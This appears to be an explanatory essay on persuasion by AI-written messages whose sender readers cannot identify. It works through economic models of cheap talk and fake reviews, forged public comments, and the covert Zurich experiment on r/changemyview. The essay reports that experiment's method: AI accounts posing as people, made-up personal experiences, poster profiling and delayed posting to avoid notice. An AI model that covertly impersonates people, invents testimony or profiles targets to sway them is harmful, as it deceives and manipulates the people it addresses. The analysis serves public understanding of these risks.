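# Persuasion by AI-written messages whose source the audience cannot identify

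## Why does it matter who is speaking?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write forum comments and letters to officials that pass for a person's own work. Campaigns, companies and private individuals use them to persuade, and the audience often cannot tell who is behind the words. The account may be anonymous, or the message may carry the name of someone who never saw it or who signed what a machine had drafted. Economists have studied persuasion by interested parties for decades, but their basic results assume that the audience knows roughly who is talking and what that person wants. An audience that cannot identify the source lacks this knowledge.

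Suppose a comment on a town's online forum says that the new bus lanes are working well and the council should pay for more of them. The reader has no view of her own. If the writer is her neighbour, who takes the bus to work every morning, she has decent evidence that the lanes work. If the writer is a lobbyist for the firm that builds them, the same comment should persuade her much less, because he would probably have posted it even if the lanes had failed. If she cannot tell who wrote it, she does not know which reaction is right.

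Economists call this *cheap talk*, meaning communication that costs the sender nothing and that the reader cannot verify, so how far she has reason to believe it depends on the sender's motives. The *sender* here is whoever has the message sent and chooses its aim, whether or not a machine wrote the words. A neighbour's report that her own journey feels quicker is cheap talk, because nobody can check it. Some forum posts are not cheap talk, because readers can check them. If the writer links to the bus company's published timings, the reader can look them up, and his motives matter less. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least as well as she claims if a piano is available.

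Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk can be informative. They imagine a firm, Rayco, which has a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and a worker, Sally, who alone knows how able she is. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can just ask her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, her answer carries no information. She may use the same words in both cases, so Rayco has to know her motive to judge how much weight to give them. Farrell and Rabin think that real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Listeners who then give a message less weight because of what they know or suspect about its sender's motives are *discounting* it.

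### Putting a number on the discount

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the exact adjustment. The reader starts with odds that the bus lanes work and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the comment is if the lanes work than if they don't. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), which deals with expert evidence, stresses that the recipient has to judge this ratio herself, by asking how likely she was to receive the message in each case, and that an expert's message changes her belief a lot only if those two likelihoods are far apart.

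Say she begins at even odds. She reckons that her neighbour would post such a comment with probability 0.6 if the lanes work and 0.15 if they don't. The ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 1, and she is now 80% confident. For the lobbyist she puts the two probabilities at 0.9 and 0.75. That ratio is only 1.2, which takes her from 50% to about 55%. The gap of 25 points is the discount. A lobbyist who would post the comment no matter what has a ratio of exactly 1 and leaves her where she started, however well he writes. (Good prose enters the sum only through those two probabilities, so a polished comment earns extra weight only if people write better about bus lanes that work, and it is hard to see why they would.)

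If a comment is anonymous, she would have to blend the neighbour's pair of probabilities with the lobbyist's, in proportions she can only guess.

### A sender whose bias the reader knows

So far we have assumed that the lobbyist doesn't change how he writes in response to his readers. A cleverer lobbyist knows that readers discount his claims and adjusts what he writes, so any discount they apply may no longer correct for his bias. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows what information readers can still get from such a lobbyist.

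Let *t* be the right amount to spend on bus lanes, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The sender knows *t*, but the reader, a councillor, does not. She reads his message and chooses a level of spending *a*. Her payoff is −(*a* − *t*)², so she does best by spending exactly *t*. His payoff is −(*a* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is his bias, so he would like her to spend *t* + *b*. We set *b* = 0.1, which means he wants somewhat more spending than is right.

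The speaker cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the councillor took his figure at face value, he would report *t* + 0.1. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would report *t* + 0.2. Farrell and Rabin point out that he can add in advance whatever she is going to subtract.

Vague talk can survive. Suppose that he has only two things to say, "low" and "high", with the line between them at some point *x*. On hearing "low" she knows that *t* lies between 0 and *x*, and picks the middle, *x*/2. On hearing "high" she picks (1 + *x*)/2. The arrangement is stable if a sender whose *t* falls exactly on the line has no preference between the two messages, which means that his ideal spending, *x* + *b*, must lie halfway between her two choices:

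*x* + *b* = ½ · [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = *x*/2 + 1/4, and so *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1 the line falls at 0.3. The sender can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the councillor then spends 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. If the true figure is 0.2, he would like her to spend 0.3, so he would happily exaggerate a little. But his only way to exaggerate is to say "above 0.3", and she would then spend 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is. He therefore does better by truthfully saying "below 0.3".

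At a bias of *b* = 0.1, the speaker can distinguish at most two intervals. In *Module 4*, lecture slides from Duke University, Jiang (2025) gives the general solution, which places the *i*-th boundary at *i*·*a*₁ + 2*i*(*i* − 1)*b*, where *a*₁ is the first boundary. Three intervals would need a first boundary below zero. A smaller bias allows more intervals, with four at *b* = 0.04 and seven at *b* = 0.01. A larger bias shrinks the "low" interval until, at *b* = 1/4 and above, it disappears and the speaker conveys nothing.

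Even the crude two-way message helps the councillor. Without it she would spend 0.5 every time, with an average squared error of 0.083; with it the error falls to 0.031. The sender gains too, because her mistakes also hurt him. These gains aren't guaranteed, because there is always a second equilibrium, which economists call *babbling*, in which she ignores every message and he has no reason to write anything informative. Some senders also have no common interest with the reader. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) notes that when the reader faces a simple yes-or-no choice, a sender who wants the same action whatever the truth is has no credible message. His message has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the lobbyist's.

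All of this depends on the councillor knowing *b*. Farrell and Rabin say so when they retell the model, describing the bias as "known to both players". She needs it to work out where the line falls, and therefore what "high" means. Suppose she thinks the sender's bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.4. He now prefers 0.65 to 0.15 for every value of *t* above zero, so he always says "high", and she always spends 0.65. Her average squared error is 0.106, which is worse than the 0.083 she would get without reading the message. The opposite mistake also increases her error. A sender with no bias could have told her the exact figure, but if she takes him for a paid lobbyist and ignores him, her error is 0.083. Economists have since built versions in which the reader is unsure of the bias, including a 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken that Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe in *Noisy talk*.

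Real senders are often less cunning than this one, and so are language models. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the sender, gave each the true number, its bias and the payoff rule, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. Under ordinary prompts the models mostly sent the true number plus the bias. At *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. A simple fixed discount works against such a sender, because the reader can subtract *b* to get the true number. But she must know the bias, since a report of 0.6 means 0.5 if the bias is 0.1, and 0.6 if there is none. Models may also not stay this naive. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium allowed, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. A game with numbers is quite different from a forum argument,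 but the result suggests that models can act strategically when a sender asks them to.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), summarising earlier laboratory work, reports that senders reveal more information than theory predicts, while receivers sometimes give biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little. Discounting a message is therefore an imprecise defence even when the receiver knows the sender's motive.

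### Three ways to hide a source

The simplest way to hide a source is to give no real name. A comment about a bus lane might come from an account such as "commuter44", so readers can't use the writer's identity to judge whether the comment is biased.

Another way to hide the source is to give a false name, either that of a particular person or a claim to belong to some group. This is worse for the reader than a blank, because she confidently discounts the message by the wrong amount. She has some protection, since an unlikely message can make her doubt the name attached to it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money, which causes worry when it comes from a family member but looks like a scam when it comes from an acquaintance, since acquaintances so seldom ask. A forger can avoid raising this doubt by writing only what the named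 person might plausibly have written, and he does not need AI to do it. Residents of three New Mexico cities said that their names had appeared falsely on letters supporting a data centre's air permits, after canvassers for the project had approached them. By August 2026, the state had heard that about 42 of more than 17,500 comments might be fraudulent, as the radio station KSFR reported in *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

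The last way is to put a real person's name on a message shaped by AI. The neighbour exists, agreed to send the comment, and may even believe it. But the arguments and tone came from software, which a campaign may have chosen. Her name lets readers identify her own stake in bus lanes, but not the campaign's.

A single batch of letters can mix messages that the named senders approved with messages they knew nothing about. In 2025 the air-quality agency for greater Los Angeles considered fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, and received more than 20,000 comments against them through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), agency staff had written to a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied.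 Two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that people had forgotten. Five replies are far too few to estimate a rate of forgery, and the agency drew no firm conclusion.

The case also shows that whether a machine wrote a text is a separate question from whose interest the text serves, or its *persuasive intent*, the sender's aim of moving the reader to a chosen view. A reader may not know the answer to either. The newspaper reported that the platform had generated the comments, but the chief executive replied that AI had not written the letters in this campaign. The consultant who ran the campaign did not answer questions about who had paid for it. Even if people had typed every letter, the board still would not know the funder's bias. If a chatbot had drafted a letter for a pensioner who was worried about the price of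 a new boiler and said so, the board would know her motive and could weigh the letter like any other resident's.

Lawmakers have so far found it easier to target the use of AI than the people who organise campaigns. By late August 2026 the California legislature had passed SB 1159, a bill that makes it unlawful to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a public agency (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026). Such a ban could reduce the number of invented signatories, but it would not show a board member who had organised the real ones.

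In the Crawford and Sobel model, machine authorship is at most a clue to *b*, the gap between the sender's interests and the reader's. If campaigns draft with AI more often than neighbours do, machine-written prose should make the reader somewhat more suspicious, by an amount that depends on the ratio of the two rates. The clue weakens as more neighbours draft with AI.

Whatever the motive behind a message, machine authorship matters when the message contains *testimony*, a claim that rests on the speaker's own word. If software made up the sentence "My journey is ten minutes shorter", there was no journey. Readers can be unaware of both the motive and the machine authorship, as they were in 2025 when researchers covertly posted AI-written comments on the Reddit debating forum r/changemyview.

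## How far can a reader discount without knowing which senders are biased?

A reader who cannot tell a neighbour from a lobbyist can still discount anonymous comments if she has some idea how common lobbyists are. On the bus-lane forum, the probability that a neighbour praises the lanes was 0.6 if they work and 0.15 if they don't, while for a lobbyist it was 0.9 and 0.75. Suppose one in ten of the people who might have written an anonymous comment is a lobbyist. The chance of seeing praise is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63 if the lanes work, and 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.21 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so praise moves a reader from even odds to a 75% probability that the lanes work. If half of the possible writers are lobbyists, the ratio drops to 1.67 and she ends at 62.5%.

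A reader who knows roughly what share of senders is biased, but not which ones, applies the same *average discount* to every message. This discount is right on average across many messages but wrong for almost any single one. If one sender in ten is a lobbyist, a neighbour's comment leaves her 75% confident in the claim, when it would have left her 80% confident under the neighbour's own name. A lobbyist's comment also leaves her 75% confident, instead of 55%. She therefore believes honest writers less than she would if she could identify them, even in a week when no lobbyist has posted.

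### Fake reviews among real ones

These calculations don't account for senders adapting to suspicious readers. Knapp (2026) works out the effects of this adaptation in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*.

In Knapp's model, a shopper reads one review, without knowing who wrote it, before deciding whether to buy a product. The product's quality and the review's rating are both numbers between 0 and 1. A real reviewer has tried the product and, in the basic version, always reports its true quality. A fake reviewer knows nothing about the product and only wants a sale. Some shoppers are naive and believe every rating. Others are aware of the fakes. They know what share of reviews is fake, work out how fake reviewers behave, and adjust their beliefs.

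One might expect fake reviewers to give top marks. Suppose they all gave exactly 1. Hardly any product is perfect, so real reviewers would almost never give that mark, and aware readers would know that a 1 was fake and ignore it. A mark of 0.98 would arouse no suspicion at all, and every fake reviewer would do better by switching to it. The same problem arises with any other single mark they might settle on. In equilibrium they spread themselves over a range, from some threshold *c* up to 1, with more of them near the top, so that no mark in the range sells better than another. Knapp's practical reading is that a fake review may temper its praise and mention a small flaw. (A language model can write the tempered version as easily as the gushing one.)

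### The highest belief a message can produce

The problem has a simple solution when every reader is aware and all levels of quality are equally likely. Let *s* be the share of fakes. Before reading anything, the reader expects a quality of 0.5.

All the marks that fake reviewers use must leave the reader with the same belief, since otherwise they would all switch to the mark that produced the highest belief. That common belief equals the threshold *c*. Fake reviewers never give a mark below *c*, because the reader would take it at face value and end up with a belief lower than *c*. They must use every mark above *c*, because the reader would fully believe any they left unused, and they would then switch to it.

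So the reviews above *c* are all the fakes plus the honest reviews of products better than *c*. The average quality of the products in these reviews must be *c*, because a reader who understands the situation believes it is *c*.

The honest reviews in the group make up a share (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) of all reviews. Their products lie evenly between *c* and 1, so on average they beat *c* by (1 − *c*)/2. The fakes make up a share *s*. They have no connection with the product's quality, so their products average 0.5 and fall short of *c* by *c* − 1/2. For the average to come out at *c*, the excess must balance the shortfall:

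(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) · (1 − *c*)/2 = *s* · (*c* − 1/2)

Doubling both sides gives (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)² = *s*(2*c* − 1), which simplifies to (1 − *s*)*c*² − 2*c* + 1 = 0. The solution between 0.5 and 1 is *c* = 1/(1 + √*s*).

Knapp's general result leads to the same place. With a share ν of naive readers, average quality *q̄* and density of quality *f*, the threshold solves

∫ from *c* to 1 of (*m* − *c*)*f*(*m*) / (*c* − (1 − ν)*q̄* − ν*m*) d*m* = *s*/(1 − *s*).

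When ν = 0, *q̄* = 1/2 and *f* = 1, the left side becomes (1 − *c*)²/(2*c* − 1), which gives the equation above. The paper's appendix also gives 1/(1 + √*s*) for this case and credits it to Jindapon and Oyarzun (2013), *Persuasive communication when the sender's incentives are uncertain*.

If 1% of reviews are fake, the ceiling is 0.91. At 10% it is 0.76, and at 50% it is 0.59, not far above the reader's starting point of 0.5. Because the ceiling depends on the square root of the share of fakes, the first few fakes lower it the most. Fakes are concentrated among the most favorable reviews, so when they are 1% of all reviews they are 10% of those above the ceiling, and when they are 10% of all reviews they are 32% of those above it. The square root also means that a platform that halves its fakes from 10% to 5% of reviews raises the ceiling only from 0.76 to 0.82.

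The balancing equation also shows that the amount of belief honest reviewers of very good products lose (its left side) equals the amount fake reviewers gain (its right side). When one review in ten is fake, a truthful review of a product of quality 1 produces a belief of 0.76. A fake review produces the same belief, even though its author has never seen the product.

A reader who applies the average discount can still learn a good deal from the reviews. Without reviews, her belief has an average squared error of 0.083. Squared error is the right measure because, in Knapp's model, her expected loss from a mistaken belief is half of it. With 10% fakes and the correct discount, the error falls to 0.019, compared with 0.008 if someone told her which reviews were fake. She therefore gets most of the possible reduction in error without identifying any fakes. With 50% fakes the discount helps much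 less, and the error is 0.057.

### Bad news still gets through

An aware reader fully believes a review below the ceiling, because nobody paid to sell the product would have given it such a mark. Economists found the same asymmetry in financial advice well before Knapp. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) consider investors who don't know whether an analyst wants to inform them or has another aim, such as raising the share price. Even slight doubt makes it impossible for the analyst to reveal everything he knows. If investors took every report at face value, an analyst who wanted a higher price would send the most favourable one, and investors would be wrong to trust it. Under certain conditions, honest analysts can credibly pass on bad news but never good news. Coarse categories, like the ones brokerages use to rate shares, also arise in the model without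 being built in.

"Impossible" here refers to full revelation, and the loss can be small. In the review model, one fake in ten thousand lowers the ceiling only to 0.99.

Real investors seem to discount good news from analysts who may be biased. In *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, Blanes i Vidal (2003) modeled a possibly biased analyst and predicted that investors would react more to bad news than to good, and that the gap would widen as they grew more suspicious. A large database of earnings forecasts supported both predictions.

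Some fake reviewers want to damage a product, so there is a floor as well as a ceiling. Knapp shows that fake reviewers who praise and those who attack use separate ranges of marks. If a tenth of all reviews are fake praise and another tenth are fake attacks, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.75 and a floor of 0.25. Readers then discount strong opinions in both directions and take only moderate ones at face value.

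### More awareness, less informative reviews

In Knapp's model, when more readers learn that fakes exist, the newly aware readers and those who stay naive both gain, but readers who were already aware lose a little.

If 10% of reviews are fake and half of readers are naive, fake reviewers use marks from 0.84 upwards. A top mark convinces a naive reader completely and leaves an aware one at 0.68, so the average belief is 0.84. When the naive share shrinks almost to nothing, a top mark raises the average belief less, so fake reviewers start using lower marks too, from 0.76 upwards. The few remaining naive readers see less exaggeration, and their average squared error falls from 0.029 to 0.026. Aware readers' error rises slightly, from 0.0185 to 0.0192, because they can no longer trust marks between 0.76 and 0.84.

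These side effects are much smaller than the direct effect. When a naive reader becomes aware, her error drops from 0.029 to about 0.019. Knapp proves that awareness raises readers' total welfare when nearly all are naive and when nearly all are aware. Numerical results suggest that this generally holds for mixes in between.

The result depends on the sender's motive being hidden. In a 2007 model by Kartik and colleagues, aware readers know exactly how biased the sender is and can subtract the exaggeration. When the share of naive readers falls in that model, the sender exaggerates more and the remaining naive readers do worse. A campaign telling people that some posts are fake could therefore help or harm the people it doesn't reach, depending on whether everyone else can identify the biased senders.

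Honest reviewers may also adapt by understating the quality of very good products. In the second half of Knapp's paper, some of them do this when they can choose their marks to help readers as much as possible. With 10% fakes and half of the readers naive, a truthful mark of 1 for a perfect product leads naive readers to estimate its quality at 1 and aware readers at 0.68. A mark of 0.84 leads both groups to estimate 0.84. Naive readers' estimates become less accurate, but aware readers' estimates improve enough to halve the average squared error, from 0.051 to 0.025.

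When an honest reviewer gives a more modest mark, fake reviewers do the same, since that mark is now the credible one. If every honest reviewer holds back, nobody uses the marks that used to fool naive readers, and the outcome is the same as if no reader were naive. Knapp proves this only for evenly spread quality, and only if naive readers and fakes are not too common. With 10% fakes, the result requires that fewer than about 52% of readers be naive. It also means that nobody can report an excellent product as excellent. Knapp compares this with a 2001 model by Morris in which an unbiased adviser slants his advice away from what a biased one would say, to avoid looking biased.

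### Anonymous promotion when posts cost money

Knapp takes the share of fakes as given. In practice, it depends on what fakes cost and what they earn, which Mayzlin (2006) models in an older paper, *Promotional Chat on the Internet*. The paper starts from an episode in August 1999, when teenagers on message boards for Britney Spears fans began to see posts recommending a new singer, Christina Aguilera. Many of the posts came from employees of a marketing firm, Electric Artists, who wrote in the style of the other fans. Mayzlin asks whether readers should keep listening to such boards once they know that marketers use them.

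Two firms sell rival products at the same price, and one product is better. Informed customers post honest recommendations of the better one. Each firm can add any number of anonymous posts praising its own product, at a cost that rises with each post. The reader sees one post, picked at random, and decides what to buy.

Suppose a board has 100 honest posts, all recommending the better product, and 100 disguised ads, 20 from the better firm and 80 from the worse one. Of the 200 posts, 120 recommend the better product, so a random post is right 60% of the time. The reader should follow it, even though half the posts are ads and most of the ads promote the worse product.

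These volumes are an equilibrium of the model for suitable costs and prices. In Mayzlin's notation, a linear cost of 100 per post and a price of 60,000 work. The worse firm promotes more because it has more to gain. The better firm's customers already praise it without being paid, and each further post in its favour adds less than the one before. But posts cost money, so the worse firm stops before its posts overwhelm those of honest customers. Mayzlin calls the cost of messages essential to the result. Honest posts are also essential, because without them a recommendation would give the reader no information.

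If each firm instead adds 10,000 posts to the 100 honest ones, a random post is right 10,100 times out of 20,100, or 50.2% of the time, and the board is nearly worthless. These volumes are assumed, and they are not an equilibrium, because in Mayzlin's model the two firms never post equally often while honest customers are posting. It is fairer to let the firms choose their volumes again after posting becomes cheaper. If all the costs in the first example fall to a hundredth, the firms post about 2,300 messages between them, and a random post is right 51% of the time. The theorem still holds, and the reader should still follow the post, but she gets very little from it. She would have to sample roughly a hundred times as many posts to be as sure as before the costs fell.

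Mayzlin did not expect costs to fall in this way. She argues that promoters must hold real conversations in their own words, and that this "rules out automated promotion". One executive she interviewed said that outsiders could not just enter a community and start promoting something. This fairly described the trade in 2006, but language models can now hold many such conversations cheaply.

Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, shows that the effect of fake praise on readers depends on which firms post more of it. If better firms post more, the fakes widen the apparent gap between good and bad products, and the forum becomes more informative. If worse firms post more, the forum becomes less informative. Either can happen, depending on whether extra praise is worth more, after costs, to a firm with a good product or to one with a bad product.

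On Amazon, the evidence points to the harmful case, in which worse products get the fake reviews. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers bought fake reviews through private Facebook groups. They measured quality as the chance that a genuine reviewer would be fully satisfied, which averaged 0.41 for these products and 0.64 for products from honest sellers. Online arguments about policy are a different market, and the side with the weaker case may not always buy more posts.

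Dellarocas also describes a "rat race". When honest opinions are precise enough, all firms would be better off if none could manipulate the forum, but each has to manipulate it because readers who expect manipulation discount a firm that abstains. Honest senders may therefore lose through both the discount and the money they spend to offset it.

A reader who follows a forum for a long time can learn more than one who sees a single post. *Fake Reviews*, by Glazer, Herrera and Perry, models genuine and fake reviews that arrive one after another. In the model, readers learn something in every period, though the fake reviews slow their learning.

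### When a hidden bias helps the reader

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find many situations in which both sides do better if the sender's bias stays hidden, whereas hidden motives only made communication worse in the cases discussed so far.

If the councillor in the spending example knows that the sender is a bus lobbyist who wants her to spend 0.3 more than the right amount *t*, he can convey nothing, because his bias is above the limit of 1/4. The same is true of a motorists' lobbyist who wants her to spend 0.3 less. Suppose instead that she knows only that the sender is equally likely to be either lobbyist.

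Each lobbyist can send one of two messages, "low" or "high". The bus lobbyist says "low" when *t* is below 0.2, and the motorists' lobbyist does so when *t* is below 0.8. The councillor averages over the two possible senders, so she spends 0.34 on hearing "low" and 0.66 on hearing "high". Neither lobbyist wants to deviate. At *t* = 0.2, the bus lobbyist's ideal is 0.5, halfway between her two choices, and when *t* is lower he prefers 0.34. Her average squared error is 0.058, compared with 0.083 when she knows who is writing. The lobbyists also gain, because she makes smaller mistakes.

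This works because the reader's doubt about who is talking limits her response. If she knew it was the bus lobbyist, she would treat "low" as very strong evidence and cut spending sharply, so he would no longer be willing to say it. Because it might be a motorist, she reacts moderately enough for the lobbyist to be honest occasionally. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers experts who may have no information and therefore stay silent. A reader who knows that an expert is biased upwards takes his silence as a sign of bad news, which is a mistake when he had nothing to report. Disclosure therefore hurts her when the bias is small.

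These results are a reason not to assume that more information about a sender always helps, but they are a weak argument for anonymity in general. The councillor's gain depends on senders having opposite biases and on her knowing how likely each bias is. If everyone who writes to her anonymously wants more spending, there is no opposing bias to limit her reaction in the same way.

### When the reader has the wrong share

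Every calculation above assumes that the reader knows the share of biased senders, which she may well not. Gandhi and colleagues tested shoppers' knowledge of this by asking 401 people what percentage of Amazon products have sellers who buy fake reviews. The average answer was 31%, compared with 19% in their data. The respondents then looked at individual product pages and earned money for accurate guesses. They put the probability of fake reviews at 42% for products whose sellers had bought them and at 39% for the other products. In a smaller follow-up, the text of the reviews did not help either. These shoppers had a usable, if exaggerated, idea of the average but could barely tell which products had fake reviews.

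Even shoppers' average discount did not clearly help them. Gandhi and colleagues used the survey answers to simulate the market. Holding prices fixed, they estimated that fake reviews lowered shoppers' welfare by 0.73% if shoppers trusted every review, and by 0.78% if they were as suspicious as the respondents. Suspicion kept shoppers from some bad purchases but also put them off good products from honest sellers. In Knapp's model, aware readers never do worse than naive ones, but those readers know the true share of fakes and how the fakes behave. When the simulation let prices change, price cuts by honest sellers made up for the harm from mistrust. A later version of *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) likewise finds that competition largely offsets this harm. Forum arguments have no price, so price cuts cannot offset mistrust of them.

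When the simulation removed every fake review but left shoppers mistrustful, honest sellers' profits were 1.7% lower than in a market with full trust. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which summarises the 2025 version, reports that mistrust hurts honest sellers more than fake reviews do. In the 2024 figures, fake reviews did more harm, so how much of the harm comes from each depends on details of the model.

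The equation for the ceiling can also show how a wrong estimate of the share of fakes affects a reader's accuracy. The table gives her average squared error when the real share differs from the one she assumes and fake reviewers respond to what she believes.

| Share of fakes the reader assumes | Error if 10% are fake | Error if 50% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| None (she believes every mark) | 0.033 | 0.167 |
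| 1% | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.019 | 0.078 |
| 50% | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| She ignores all reviews | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When half of all reviews are fake, a reader who assumes 10% are fake loses nearly all the benefit of reading them, and one who assumes 1% would do better not to read them at all. Too much suspicion harms the reader less here, but it harms honest reviewers a lot. If she assumes 50% are fake when only 10% are, the highest her estimate of a product can go is 0.59 instead of 0.76, and an excellent product looks barely better than average.

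Mere uncertainty about the share of biased senders is easier to handle, at least for a single message. A reader who thinks 10% and 50% are equally likely can use 30%, which gives a ceiling of 0.65. If 30% is wrong, reading more messages doesn't protect her, because she weighs every message using the same mistaken figure.

The sender also has to guess what the reader believes. Miura and Yamashita (2018), in *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, note that earlier models of uncertain bias, including those of Morgan and Stocken and of Li and Madarász, assume that everyone knows the odds of bias and knows that everyone else knows them. They give the example of a sincere referee who thinks a candidate is "very good" but writes "extremely good" because he expects the employer to discount his letter. An employer who takes the letter literally will think too highly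 of the candidate, while one who expects exaggeration may still discount it too much. Miura and Yamashita prove that, in the worst case, any truth can lead to any decision, even when both sides know that the bias is close to zero. This result depends on particular beliefs about each other's beliefs, and they do not claim that ordinary readers and writers hold them.

Discounting is even harder when the share of biased comments changes, because the reader has to notice the change. A shopper finds out whether the headphones break, but someone who reads on a forum that a stranger's bus journey has become quicker never learns whether it did. The forum reader bases her estimate of the biased share on years of use, during which a fake comment took somebody several minutes to write. An operator with a language model can raise that share within a day, and if the new comments look like the old ones,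 she will keep applying the old discount.

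## What did the covert experiment on r/changemyview show?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, using 34 accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. Users of this forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even in part, they award its writer a *delta*. The researchers used these awards to measure how persuasive their comments were.

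Commenters on r/changemyview openly try to persuade. The rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post, so the poster learns almost nothing from the fact that someone disagrees with her. She has to go by the arguments and by what commenters say about their own lives. She could judge the arguments in the researchers' comments like anyone else's, but she didn't know that an AI had made up the personal experiences they described.

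### How the system produced a comment

The researchers described their design in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unsigned summary they wrote while the experiment was still running. A language model with web access first checked whether a writer could answer each new post using only knowledge from before 2024. If so, the system assigned the post at random to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them.

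In the *generic* condition, the models that wrote the replies received only the post's title and text. In the *personalised* condition, they also received the gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation that another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For the *community-aligned* condition, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on old comments that had won deltas, to match the forum's style. The generic and personalised replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all 2024 models and far weaker than those of late 2026.

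The system generated 16 replies to each post, and another model compared them in pairs, eliminating one each time until a single reply was left. A researcher then reviewed it for harmful or unethical content, which was the main human work each comment needed. The account waited a random interval before posting, typically around 15 minutes and never less than ten, presumably because a polished reply within seconds would have looked odd.

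### What the randomised comparison supports

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and discarded those that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. They report these results:

| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

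The experiment randomly assigned each post to an AI condition, so the differences between those conditions are its most trustworthy results. They provide little evidence that AI persuades people better after profiling them. The Decoder reported that the personalised AI was the most persuasive, but its lead over the generic AI was 1.2 percentage points. If each condition kept about a third of the 478 posts, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly 7 points worse to 10 points better, so profiling may have made the AI modestly more or modestly less persuasive.

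The community-aligned comments won about half as many deltas as the generic ones. This difference is probably real, although its interval only just excludes zero. It is surprising because one would expect sounding like the forum's regulars to help. But the style may not be the cause, since the community-aligned condition used one retrained model, while the others used three off-the-shelf ones.

### Are the comments really six times as persuasive as people's?

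The researchers' main claim was that their comments did three to six times as well as those of human users. This comparison is weaker because nobody randomised posts between AI and human writers. Human users chose which posts to answer, how soon, and how much effort to make. The researchers say the result held when they allowed for how quickly each comment appeared, and was consistent across topics and levels of readability. Their counting rule also favoured the humans, since a person's direct reply got credit for a delta awarded anywhere in the conversation below it.

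Still, the system always submitted the best of 16 drafts, while the human average includes hastily written comments. A better comparison is with people who argue there often. The researchers ranked the generic AI above 98% of users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and above 96% of the "experts" among them, who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The community-aligned AI ranked above 88% of the frequent users and 75% of the experts.

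All of these figures come from the 478 posts that remained up and exclude 583 that were deleted. The forum requires posters to answer their challengers within three hours, so many of the deleted posts may have come from people who lost interest. Such people award few deltas, so excluding their posts raises the success rate. The researchers don't report whether they also excluded deleted posts from the human baseline. If they didn't, the comparison is biased in the AI's favor. The deletions also came after the comments, so some posters might have deleted their posts because a reply embarrassed them or changed their minds.

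Assuming the conditions were of equal size, the published rates imply roughly 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts. If the deleted posts produced none, the rate over all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments for the whole experiment, or 7.7%. That rate is nearly three times the human baseline of 2.7%, but it would put the AI below the 88th percentile of frequent users instead of near the top.

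The lower figure is also inaccurate, because it counts comments under posts whose authors had left and may count some that Reddit had hidden. The researchers abandoned their paper before anyone could reconcile the totals. It seems safe to conclude that the AI comments won deltas more often than the average human comment, but it is much less certain whether they did so three times or six times as often.

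The comparison with human users also assumes that none of them had help from AI, as The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes. If some did, the baseline for unaided people may be too high. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that some of the posters may have been bots, in which case some of the persuasion was between language models.

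### What a delta measures

A delta can reflect a small change of view. In a sample conversation the researchers reproduce, a user who wants higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects awards one and thanks the writer for raising factors she had ignored, but she may still have believed in higher pay. Nobody checked what the posters thought a month later.

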